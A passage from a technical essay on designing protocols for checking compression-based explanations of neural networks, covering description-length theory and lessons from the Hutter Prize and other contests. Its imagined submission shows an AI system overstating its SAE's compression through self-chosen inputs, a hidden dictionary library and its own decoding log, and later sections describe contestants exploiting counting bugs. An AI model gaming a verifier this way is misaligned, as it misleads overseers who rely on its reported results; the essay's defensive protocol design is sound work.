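Decoding wouldn't have caught this. A decoder with the affected weights could have rebuilt the validation text from the claimed number of bits, so 1.043 may well have been a correct description length. According to its documentation on Mintlify, the contest even allowed entries to include training data for use during evaluation, as long as it fit within the 16 MB. But the score was also meant to measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and decoding a message correctly doesn't show what its author had access to when writing it.

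The leak lowered the score by 0.015 at most, much less than the unnormalised caches did, because a small model can't memorise much of 40,000 documents in ten minutes. The small gain made the error harder to notice than a score of 0.1 would have been. The organisers could have caught it by retraining the models on data they had prepared themselves, which would have taken ten minutes per entry.

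## What is gained by fixing the code before the explanation is written?

Contestants in Parameter Golf saw one another's scores on the validation text and kept revising their entries, so some of their gains may have come from luck with that text. Fixing the code before anyone sees the data gives a checker a simple limit on how much luck can help.

### How much can luck save?

Suppose a random process produces data x with probability P(x). The ideal code for that process uses −log2 P(x) bits. An explainer who hasn't seen x proposes another code, with lengths L(x). It may turn out shorter, but the chance that it saves k bits or more is small:

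Pr[ L(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) − k ] ≤ 2^(−k).

Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this the no-hypercompression inequality. The proof is short:

1. Call x lucky if the new code saves at least k bits on it. Rearranging the condition gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) × 2^(−L(x)) for every lucky x.
2. Add up both sides over all lucky x. The left side becomes the probability of getting a lucky x.
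3. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1, so the right side is at most 2^(−k).

The proof requires only that the code satisfies the Kraft inequality and that nobody adapted it to x. It holds however clever the code is and however long the explainer worked on it.

A single fixed object, such as one network's weights, has no probability, but we can still count how many files a code can shorten. There are 2^n files of n bits, and a prefix code has at most 2^(n−k) codewords of n−k bits or fewer, so it can shorten at most one file in 2^k by k bits or more. If the file system marks where each message ends, the code doesn't have to be a prefix code, and the limit is about twice as high, which is equivalent to reducing k by one bit.

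*Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* turns any compressor into a statistical test this way. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a truly random file at or below 1%, a tester can reject only files that the compressor shortens by at least 7 bits, or 8 if it doesn't use a prefix code.

Fixing the code in advance establishes less about a trained network than it seems to. Gzip shrank the weights of a 38-million-parameter network to 92.2% of their size, saving about 47 million bits even if we count only 16 bits per weight. If the weights were random coin flips, the chance of saving that much would be below 2^(−47,000,000). But nobody thought the weights were random, and compressing them didn't show how the network works. A short description under a code fixed in advance does show that the network belongs to a very small set of files. It doesn't explain how the network came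 to be in that set, because training doesn't pick files at random.

A more realistic P makes a better test. For example, P might be the best existing statistical model of a network's activations. A large saving would then be strong evidence against that model, but it would not prove that the new explanation is right. The value 2^(−k) is also not the probability that the explanation is wrong.

### The price of choosing afterwards

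Suppose the explainer writes m codes in advance, looks at the data and reports the shortest result. Each code has a chance of at most 2^(−k) of saving k bits by luck, so the chance that at least one does is at most m × 2^(−k). To restore the 2^(−k) bound, the explainer has to add log2 m bits to the reported length, which is also the number of bits needed to tell the decoder which code to use.

For example, someone might train SAEs with 1,000 combinations of dictionary size, precision and sparsity, which makes the price log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. The table gives the limit on the probability of a lucky saving if the explainer doesn't pay it:

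| Bits saved | One code fixed in advance | Best of 1,000 codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | no limit |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 98% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 33 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,049 |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

This strictness is needed because an explainer can choose codes that shorten different data by chance, even though similar codes tend to shorten the same data. Take 1,024 codes, one for each pattern of 10 bits. Each code saves 9 bits on files that begin with its pattern and adds one bit to all other files. Every file begins with one of the patterns, so the best code always saves 9 bits, even on coin flips. (BARF did much the same with its 256 methods.) Naming the chosen code takes 10 bits, which turns the saving into a loss of one bit.

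If the checker has a list of the allowed settings, identifying the chosen one adds very few bits. The public GPT-2 SAE uses 1,405 bits for a single token, and even a million settings would add only 20 bits to the whole description. The number of added bits depends on how many settings are allowed, not how many the explainer tried. If 1,000 are allowed, someone who looks at the data, guesses which setting will do best and runs only that one has still chosen from 1,000.

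Naming one of the roughly 2,000 entries in OpenAI's contest takes 11 bits, while a lead of 0.001 bits per byte amounts to about 151,000 bits on the validation text. If contestants had fixed all the entries before anyone saw the text, picking the best one afterward would have made no practical difference to the result. But they wrote new entries in response to earlier scores, so 11 bits is too small a correction for the selection. Hidden test files avoid this problem as long as nobody gets repeated feedback on them.

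If the explainer can invent a code after seeing the data, there is no limit to how much they can overstate the compression. The Bactra Review's *Stochastic Complexity in Statistical Inquiry* points out that a code tailored to the data can always reduce the description to one bit and still obey the Kraft inequality. Such a code exists for every possible dataset, and the explainer simply picks the one that matches the data.

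Even if the list of possible codes is open-ended, identifying one takes a finite number of bits. Grünwald gives a simple way to name the kth code on such a list in about 2 log2 k + 1 bits. The message consists of enough 0s to show how many binary digits k needs, then a 1, then k itself. Naming the thousandth code this way takes about 21 bits, compared with 10 on a fixed list of 1,000.

If the list contains every possible decoder program, from shortest to longest, a decoder of n bits comes at about position 2^n. Naming it therefore takes about 2n bits, or slightly more than n with a better code for whole numbers. Counting the decoder's length is thus the same rule as adding log2 m bits, applied to a list of all programs.

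### Averaging instead of choosing

*Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that a list of candidate models becomes a code only once someone specifies how to use them. Giving each dataset its length under whichever candidate fits it best doesn't produce a code, because those lengths are too short. The number of extra bits a real code needs, compared with the best candidate in hindsight, is its regret. For a two-part code with m equally likely candidates, the regret is log2 m.

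A mixture code averages the candidates' probabilities, using weights w1, w2 and so on that add up to 1:

Q(x) = w1 P1(x) + w2 P2(x) + …

Since Q(x) is at least as large as any single term, the mixture needs at most log2(1/wj) bits more than candidate j. With equal weights this bound is again log2 m, but the actual excess can be much smaller. If all 1,000 settings describe the data equally well, the mixture gives the data the same probability as each of them does, so the regret is zero. A two-part code would still use 10 bits to name one of them. Grünwald shows that a mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights. But the mixture's decoder has to run all 1,000 candidates.

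The weights still favour some candidates over others. Normalised maximum likelihood, or NML, avoids choosing weights by giving every dataset the same regret. Start with the probability that each dataset has under its own best-fitting candidate, and divide by the sum of these probabilities over all possible datasets:

Q(x) = max P(x) / Σ max P(y).

For two flips of a coin with an unknown probability of heads, the calculation fits in a small table:

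| Flips | Probability under the best-fitting coin | NML probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 1 | 0.4 |
| heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| tails, tails | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1 |

Under the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, every sequence takes log2 2.5, or 1.32 bits, more than it would under its own best coin. This excess is called regret. Any other code must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, so its regret on that sequence is higher. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret, which statisticians call the minimax regret. Yuri Shtarkov proved this in 1987.

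The sum also measures how flexible a set of candidates is, because it grows with the number of datasets they can fit well. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the formula for coins. For 1,000 flips the sum comes to about 40.3, so although there are infinitely many possible coins, 1,000 flips can distinguish only about 40 of them. The regret is log2 40.3, or 5.33 bits. Here is how it compares with two mixtures of all possible coins:

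| Code for 1,000 flips | Regret with 0 heads | Regret with 100 heads | Regret with 500 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture with equal weights | 9.97 | 5.39 | 4.66 |
| Mixture with Jeffreys weights | 5.81 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| NML | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Jeffreys weights put more weight on very biased coins than equal weights do. Their code lengths are close to those of normalized maximum likelihood (NML) for every sequence, including those that are nearly all heads or all tails, where equal weights do badly.

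NML has two problems in practice. The first is that the sum is infinite for many common models of continuous data, including a Gaussian with an unknown mean. Statisticians then restrict the range of the parameters or add what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, which specifies the data on which the code should do especially well. They concede that this choice is often partly subjective. The second problem is computation, because calculating NML for a network that sorts 15,000 images into ten classes would require training it on each of the 10^15,000 possible ways to label the images.

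### Predicting each item from the earlier ones

A prequential code is much easier to compute. It predicts each item from the ones before it, and its length is the total log loss of these predictions. For coin flips, the French mathematician Laplace suggested giving heads a probability of

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

The result equals the equal-weight mixture over all coins, without any explicit averaging. Adding ½ to the number of heads and 1 to the number of flips instead gives the mixture with Jeffreys weights. The plain frequency of heads fails because after two tails it gives heads probability zero, and no finite message could then encode a head.

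Prequential codes don't always match the others so closely. In *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, Grünwald and de Rooij studied codes that predict using the parameters that best fit the data so far. They found that these codes can do better or worse than mixtures and NML when the data come from outside the set of candidates.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier showed that prequential coding could compress a dataset's labels well even with large neural networks. They argued that the message must contain a description of the trained network, since the recipient ends up with the network as well as the labels. But every bit of the message encodes a label, so it wasn't clear how many bits to attribute to the network.

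For a two-part code this is easier. As Finzi and colleagues note, its regret is at least the length of the part that states the model. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for prequential codes in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* Their regret is

R = L_preq − L_final,

where L_preq is the length of the prequential message and L_final is the number of bits the finished network would need for the same labels.

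They keep the inputs fixed and imagine drawing new labels many times, so that the same training procedure produces different weights θ. Let T(θ) be the probability that it produces θ. If training involves no randomness of its own, then on average

R ≥ −log2 T(θ).

The right side is the length of the weights in the ideal code for what this procedure tends to produce. If training is random, the bound applies to the length minus the random bits the recipient recovers, as in bits-back coding.

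No code for the labels is shorter on average than the ideal one, so on average L_preq is at least −log2 P(labels). If the weights are a fixed function of the labels, P(labels) equals T(θ) times the probability of the labels given θ. The proof also assumes that the finished network gives the correct labels at least as high a probability as someone could by inferring them from the weights. Under that assumption, L_final is at most −log2 P(labels) + log2 T(θ), and subtracting L_final from L_preq gives the bound.

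Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly for a real network. They expect it to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. The second condition is doubtful, since changing a single label would probably change the last digits of some weight. But a slightly weaker bound doesn't need this assumption. If the labels determine the weights, encoding the weights can't take more bits on average than encoding the labels, so L_preq itself is an upper bound. For a network that fits its labels almost perfectly, L_final is close to zero, so the two bounds are nearly equal.

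The result is still hard for a checker to use. It bounds an average over many imagined training runs rather than the length of one particular network. Nobody can write down T, and the recipient also needs the inputs and the whole training procedure.

Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between a network's loss on test images and its final training loss. Much of that correlation may arise because both measures subtract the same training loss. The regret per image is the average loss on images the network hadn't yet trained on, minus the final training loss. Three of 99 networks trained on a related collection, CIFAR-100, fitted their training data badly and had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any length.

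### Saved bits as evidence

Statisticians have another way to express the no-hypercompression inequality. An e-value is a number, never negative, that someone calculates from data and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is a distribution P0, and a code fixed in advance has lengths L(x), then

E = 2^(−log2 P0(x) − L(x)) = 2^(−L(x)) / P0(x)

is an e-value. To average it, multiply by P0(x) and add over all x. P0 cancels, which leaves a sum of terms 2^(−L(x)), and by the Kraft inequality that is at most 1. A saving of k bits is therefore an e-value of 2^k.

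We can think of E as the winnings from a one-dollar bet at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. Saving 10 bits turns the dollar into $1,024. If a gambler with 1,000 theories splits the dollar equally among them, the total winnings match those of the mixture code. A gambler who waits for the result and then claims to have bet the whole dollar on the best theory can exaggerate the winnings by a factor of up to 1,000, or about 10 bits.

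*Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) connects e-values to the difference between two description lengths. When the null hypothesis is a set of distributions, such as all possible coins, a poor code for that set would make any rival look good. Comparing the rival with the member of the set that fits the data best in hindsight is always safe, because the rival saves at least as much against every other member.

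The choice of code also affects when a checker may stop. With a prequential code, the checker can check the saving after each item and stop at any point, because if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the saving ever reaches k bits is at most 2^(−k). *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that NML lacks this guarantee. For the coin, NML for two flips gives "heads, tails" a probability of 10%, but NML for three flips gives the sequences that begin with "heads, tails" a total of 10.3%. It's as if the gambler could increase an earlier bet after seeing how it turned out. A checker who uses NML should therefore fix the amount of data in advance.

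### Every universal code leaves something out

Mixtures, NML and prequential codes are all called universal codes. Grünwald considers the name misleading because they are universal only relative to a chosen set of candidates. For example, if 1,000 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, half of them are heads, so NML for coins needs about 1,005 bits, and an explainer who noticed the obvious pattern would get no credit.

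Urdshals and colleagues point out that when two parties agree on a neural network architecture, they also agree on its biases, because the code gives shorter codewords to functions that take up more of the space of weights. Another architecture could reverse which of two functions gets the shorter codeword.

The checker can add models to the set, although no practical set covers every pattern. Suppose the message begins with one bit that chooses between ordinary coins and models in which each flip depends on the previous one. A prequential code with the ½ rule then describes the alternating flips in about 13 bits, including that first bit, and the descriptions of other sequences become only one bit longer.

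If two explainers submit descriptions of the same network for one fixed decoder, anyone can run it and confirm which description is shorter, however narrow the set of candidates. The limit on how much compression can arise by luck also holds even if every candidate is false, because its proof uses only the Kraft inequality. Another code might reverse the ranking, but neither explainer can switch to it after seeing the result without adding the bits needed to specify it to their description's length.

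## What should a checker specify before any explanation is submitted?

Fixing the code in advance limits what an explainer can gain by luck, but only if the checker has settled every choice that could change the count. The rules of the Hutter Prize, also called the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, are a useful model because contestants have worked under versions of them since 2006. The contest uses a 1 GB Wikipedia extract called enwik9. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024.

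### The object and the inputs

The checker should publish the object that explainers will describe, along with a hash of it. *About the Test Data* (2011) gives the exact size of enwik9 and its MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, so contestants can confirm they have the right file. People can now make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so a new protocol should use SHA-256. For a network, the hash should cover the weights, the tokenizer and the code that runs them, since a change to any of these can change the behaviour. If the target is a set of activations, the checker should compute them once, round them to the agreed precision and hash the resulting file, because two machines could compute different values.

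The checker should make some inputs public, so that explainers can develop their methods, and keep others hidden for the final count. An explainer can't write a message about text it hasn't seen, so it has to submit an encoder as well as a decoder. The checker runs the encoder on the hidden activations and passes the message to the decoder. Before any submissions arrive, the checker should also publish a hash of the hidden text combined with a long random number. The hash stops the checker from later swapping in text that suits a favoured explainer, and the random number keeps explainers from testing guesses about the text against the hash.

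The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* explains that the contest doesn't use a hidden test file because nobody could ever be sure that it hadn't leaked. Instead, the committee counts the decompressor's size towards the total, so hiding part of enwik9 in it saves nothing. This rule is enough when the only goal is to describe one file. But a checker who wants an explanation to cover a network's behaviour on other inputs has to test it on other inputs. The checker can avoid leaks more easily with a network, by running it on text written after the submission deadline.

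### The language and the free libraries

The protocol should name the exact version of the language and list every library that explainers can use without adding to the count. Programs entered for the Hutter Prize, for example, must run on Windows or Linux without extra installations. They may use standard libraries for tasks such as reading and writing files, but may not get input from the network, dictionaries or any other files.

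Even this leaves room for argument, because the rules accept both C++ and Python. Python's standard libraries include several compressors, while the C++ standard library has none. In *Question about Python option*, Harly H. (2023) asked how the committee would calculate the size of a program that used only Python's standard libraries.

When the target is a set of activations, the most important library to exclude is the network itself. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, and naming a token takes at most 16 bits. A program containing GPT-2 and 10 million tokens of text could therefore recompute all the activations at one layer from about 2.1 billion bits, while storing them directly at 7 bits per number takes 53.8 billion. This program is far shorter than any exact description that uses an SAE, but it explains nothing about the activations except that running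 GPT-2 produces them.

A checker who wants an explanation made of separate parts has to restrict the decoder, for example by allowing it only to add up dictionary vectors and then apply a correction.

### Numbers and errors

The protocol should count bits rather than parameters, because a single parameter can store a whole corpus. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical penalty on the number of parameters, would count a number that stored all of enwik9 as about 15 bits, according to the Hutter Prize page.

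All arithmetic that affects the output should use integers, and the checker should specify the compiled program as well as its source code. Mahoney (2009) reports that two builds of the compressor paq8p, compiled for different processor instructions, could not always decompress each other's archives.

The simplest way to handle errors is to set the tolerance to zero and have the checker write the residual code. The Hutter Prize works much like this. A contestant with a lossy compressor can add a table of errors, which the decompressor uses to restore the exact text. The contest's organisers argue for encoding even apparent noise, because it is hard to say in advance what counts as noise. For instance, whether someone typed y instead of z probably depends on the keyboard layout in their country, and therefore on the article's subject, which is a pattern a compressor can learn.

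If the checker allows some error, the protocol has to specify how the error is measured, how much is allowed and on which inputs. The checker should also apply any improvement in the residual code to the code for the raw activations, or the comparison will favour the explanation.

### Running the decoder and counting the bytes

Time and memory limits make sure that the checker can afford to decode every entry. Each program entered for the Hutter Prize must finish within

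70,000 / T hours,

where T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. The Lenovo laptop that the committee uses scores about 1,427 on one core, which gives 49 hours, about half the 100 hours in the contest's older answers. Programs can use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processor. The organisers also want to reward ideas more than spending on hardware.

Everything the decoder needs should arrive in one file, and every byte of it should count. The prize's formula goes further:

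S = compressor + self-extracting archive.

An entrant can instead submit the decompressor separately, but then it counts twice:

S = compressor + 2 × decompressor + archive.

Without the factor of 2, someone could put the whole archive inside the decompressor and submit a trivial compressor that outputs an empty file. The total would be about the same as for a self-extracting archive alone, so the entrant could avoid submitting a real compressor. The factor falls to 1 if the compressor and decompressor are the same program. The committee also adds the length of any command-line options, which stops entrants from hiding data there for free, much as BARF hides data in file names.

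The Hutter Prize counts the compressor's size because its founder, Marcus Hutter, wants programs that learn from the text by themselves. Counting it makes large handmade word tables add two to three times as much to the total size. A checker of explanations can leave out the encoder because the recipient doesn't need it, as long as the decoder can't read the encoder.

Contests measure the size of a decompressor in different ways. Mahoney counts the size of a zip archive containing it, and the Global Data Compression Competition's *Rules and Conditions* specifies compressing it with bzip2 at the strongest setting. Either method works if the checker announces it beforehand and uses it for everyone.

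Finally, the checker has to decode the message on a machine that doesn't contain the target, then compare the output with the target. The Hutter Prize committee runs the programs on its own machines, then waits at least 30 days for public comment. Winners must publish documented source code before they get paid, so outsiders can look for hidden inputs that a successful run wouldn't reveal.

### An imagined submission

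Suppose an AI system submits an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 and claims that the SAE describes the activations in 14 billion bits, a saving of 74%. The checker has fixed 10 million hidden tokens, 7 bits per activation and a tolerance of zero. The SAE performs like the public one, with 65 active entries and 7% of the variance unexplained, and the residual estimate again assumes Gaussian errors and equal variances.

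| Item | What the AI submits | Checker's decision | Millions of bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Activations from its own graphics processor | Rejected in favour of the file with the published hash | 0 |
| Inputs | Public text, without the first token of each passage | Rejected; the encoder runs on every hidden token | 0 |
| Library | A "concepts" package that contains the dictionary | Charged at 16 bits per number | 307 |
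| Settings | The best of 1,000 permitted settings | Charged log2 1,000, or 10 bits | 0.00001 |
| Active entries | 65 places and values per token | Accepted and charged | 14,050 |
| End of each token's list | Nothing | Charged 8 bits per token to state the number of entries | 80 |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit floating point | Rejected until the AI resubmits with integers | 0 |
| Errors | A report that the SAE explains 93% of the variance | Charged for the residual | 39,030 |
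| Labels | English descriptions of the entries | Accepted in a separate document that the decoder can't read | 0 |
| Decoding | A log showing a successful run | Ignored; the checker runs the decoder | 0 |

The total is about 53,467 million bits, compared with 53,760 million for the raw activations. The AI's description is shorter, but by 0.5% rather than 74%, and it would save nothing if the SAE left 7.4% of the variance unexplained on the hidden text.

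The decoding run takes little computation. Adding up 65 vectors of 768 numbers takes about 50,000 multiplications per token, or 500 billion for the whole text, which an ordinary processor can do in minutes. Decoding the residual takes longer.

Leaving the labels out of the count is a judgment call. Counting them would push explainers to make the labels shorter and less readable, without changing what the decoder produces. But leaving them out means the count is no evidence that the labels are right.

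### How much does the checker have to trust?

The checker has to trust the decoder, the comparison, the program that counts bytes, and whatever stops the decoder from accessing the target. It doesn't have to trust the AI or its encoder. For the SAE format, the decoder only unpacks integers, multiplies and adds them, and decodes a residual, which might take a few hundred lines of code.

A more general decoder can stay small too. Mahoney designed the ZPAQ format so that each archive describes its own decompression algorithm, which lets one fixed decoder read archives made with methods invented later. In a contest, the description of the method would add to the length of the message, but the checker wouldn't have to trust any new code.

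Several groups have gone further and proved that decompressors are correct. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, wrote a compressor and a decompressor for Deflate, the format behind zip and gzip, and proved that the decompressor always reverses the compressor. Coq is a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They assumed that their mathematical definition matched the published Deflate standard, but they could only test this because the standard is written in English. An early version of the definition got one of the length codes wrong.

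Such a program still has to pass through a translator and a compiler before it can run, and a bug in either could break it. Carlsson and Rönning addressed this in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL* (2022) by using CakeML, a compiler that other researchers had proved correct. They ran out of time to implement the whole Deflate standard.

AI has since made these proofs much easier to produce. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, published in early 2026, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reported that Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Claude also proved that decompression returns the original data at every compression level. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week, and the proof is 32,000 lines long. The theorem covers inputs below 1,073,741,824 bytes, so enwik9 fits, but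 the 6.7 GB of activations in the example above would have to be split into separate pieces.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the programmer kirancodes then set a Claude agent to attack the library, called lean-zip. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the unverified code that reads zip file headers, which crashed on a 156-byte file whose listed size was in the exabytes. The second was a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on and every proof about such a program assumes is correct.

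For a checker, the overflow is the more worrying of the two. If a decoder produces the wrong bytes, the comparison fails, and the worst outcome is that an honest explainer loses. But if a message can write outside the memory set aside for it, a hostile explainer might take control of the decoder and read the target or change the result. (kirancodes didn't show that anyone could do this with lean-zip.)

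A checker would benefit more from a proof that no message can make the decoder crash or access memory outside its own than from a proof that decompression reverses compression. The checker only needs an answer today, and can get it by decompressing each file and comparing it with the original. Senjak and Hofmann mention this alternative, but they wanted a proof because an archive may have to remain readable for 50 years on machines that don't exist yet. Even with a proof that the decoder is safe, running the decoder on one machine and the comparison on another is a sensible precaution.

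AI can help with these narrower proofs as well. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Zstandard decoder written in Lean, which works by moving between numbered states in a table. Several language models proved in about 20 minutes that every step leads to a valid state, which a fast decoder has to rely on without checking each time. This decoder is ten times slower than the standard tool, and its author hasn't published the code. *3DGen* uses AI agents to produce provably correct parsers and has been tried on 20 internet formats, so it could help with the kind of component that failed in lean-zip.

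None of this work verifies a decoder for explanations of neural networks, but the SAE decoder is much simpler than zlib.

### How a published code can mislead

A checker can follow the whole protocol and still choose a code that favours one method. The format in the imagined submission lists the 65 active entries one after another. Their order doesn't matter, since the decoder only adds them up, but the message still specifies one of 65! orders, which takes log2 65!, or about 302 bits per token. Encoding the entries as an unordered set would save those bits and raise the SAE's total saving from 0.3 billion bits to 3.3 billion, without changing the SAE. Someone who disliked SAEs could choose the list format, and few people would notice.

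Something similar happens in NeuroGolf 2026, a contest to build tiny networks that solve visual puzzles. As zikuanqi (2026), in *NeuroGolf 2026*, explains, a network that passes every example scores

max(1, 25 − ln(memory in bytes + number of parameters)).

Which puzzles look simple depends partly on which operations the contest organisers allowed. Flipping a picture along its diagonal takes no parameters, because the permitted language has a built-in operation for it. Filling in an enclosed area takes about 1,800. The contest bans loops, so zikuanqi's network repeats the same step 58 times, but in a language with loops the step would appear only once.

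Uncounted or undercounted libraries are harder to spot. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, as jamesrahenry describes it, asks contestants to predict a random network's average outputs from its weights. It limits computation rather than description length, but its organisers faced the same accounting problem. Their program undercounted the work done by a standard function for solving equations. williawa reported in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides* that contestants could rewrite ordinary matrix multiplications as calls to this function and have only a small fraction of them counted. The top entry at the time did this.

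Contestants also moved work into their own compiled code, where the program couldn't count operations. The organisers added an amount to the total based on how long that code ran, but the rate was too low. *Recommendation* reports that, for some top entries, counted operations made up less than 0.1% of the total. Identical files also got quite different scores at different times because running times varied. A checker who wants repeatable limits should count processor instructions instead of hours.

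Optimising against a published code can be legitimate. *cmix-obias*, a submission to the Hutter Prize, includes 23,002 bytes of network weights trained in advance. The prize allows this, and also allows programs that work only on enwik9, because everything learned beforehand is included in the byte count.

Checking is harder when the developer controls the network as well as the explanation, and trains the network to look simple. De Andrade and colleagues weren't trying to mislead anyone, but they showed that training with a penalty on bits can produce activations that compress very well. If the description is exact, the network really is that simple under the code. But the description could miss awkward behaviour that stays within the permitted error or appears only on inputs that the checker is unlikely to choose.

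### Remedies

Reporting results under several codes makes a biased code easier to notice. Compression researchers already do this. In Ribeiro and colleagues' challenge, ranking by size and ranking by a mix of size and speed gave different winners. The Hutter Prize and Mahoney's benchmark use the same file under different limits, so large transformers that are too slow for the prize can still compete in the benchmark. For explanations of networks, using several codes is still a proposal. The checker would have to choose the codes and publish every result, since an explainer would pick the most flattering one. The codes should also come from people who disagree about which methods are best, or they may all share a bias.

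A checker could also accept one explanation as shorter than another only if the difference exceeds the cost of translating between codes. Suppose two explanations take L and M bits in code A, where M is larger and is the best the second explainer can do. By the argument behind the invariance theorem, the first needs at most L + t bits in code B and the second at least M − s, where t and s are the lengths of the translators in the two directions. The ranking therefore holds in both codes when

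M − L > t + s.

If each translator is 100,000 bits long, the high end of the estimate by Bauwens and colleagues, the difference has to exceed 200,000 bits. A lead of 30,000 bits, such as 300,000 against 330,000, wouldn't qualify.

No contest here uses this rule, but some require a minimum margin. A new Hutter Prize record must be at least 1% shorter than the previous one, now about 8.9 million bits, or 44 times the 200,000 bits. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI required records to win by 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with enough training runs to show p < 0.01. OpenAI meant that margin to rule out lucky runs, not differences between codes.

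The translation rule doesn't protect against the biased list format, because the explainer can't send a translator when an SAE format has a fixed decoder. As a compromise, the checker could let each explainer supply a small program that unpacks the message before the fixed decoder reads it, and count the program's bytes toward the message's length. A limit of 100 KB would leave room for a good compressor (according to the Hutter Prize, most competitive decompressors are smaller than that) but not for a copy of GPT-2. The program would remove the 302 bits per token, and its own small size would be counted only once.

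Hidden inputs make it harder to tailor a description to the test, and they have a longer record. They worked in the 2026 compression challenge, and Tan, Li and Shen's *Uncheatable Eval* uses newly published text to make the same kind of tailoring harder. Gwern argues that the Hutter Prize should switch to future text too, and that its strict limits on a fixed file have steered it away from the large-scale methods that turned out to matter. However, hidden inputs don't correct for a code that favours one kind of description on all inputs.

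The people who write the code should also have no stake in who wins. Members of the Hutter Prize committee can't receive prize money, and they can publish their own compressors only when no other submission is awaiting verification. De Moura similarly argues that a software company has a conflict of interest if it supplies both the AI and the verifier. He has an interest in the matter himself because he develops Lean, but his point applies equally to an AI developer that writes the reference code for explanations of its own models.

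Some flaws will appear only after people start competing. The organisers of the white-box contest fixed their counting program and rescored the entries. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* lists the changes, which include counting 64-bit arithmetic twice as heavily as 32-bit and counting the previously uncounted copying and sorting of data. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) found that two suspiciously good entries at the top were gone after the final rescoring, while nearly all the other scores stayed the same.

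Such repairs change a code that was supposed to be fixed. The Hutter Prize reserves the right to change its rules at any time and leaves the final decision to Marcus Hutter. A checker of AI systems should be more restrictive. It should correct only errors in the counting, publish each correction as a new version, and rescore every submission under that version, including those that benefited from the old one.
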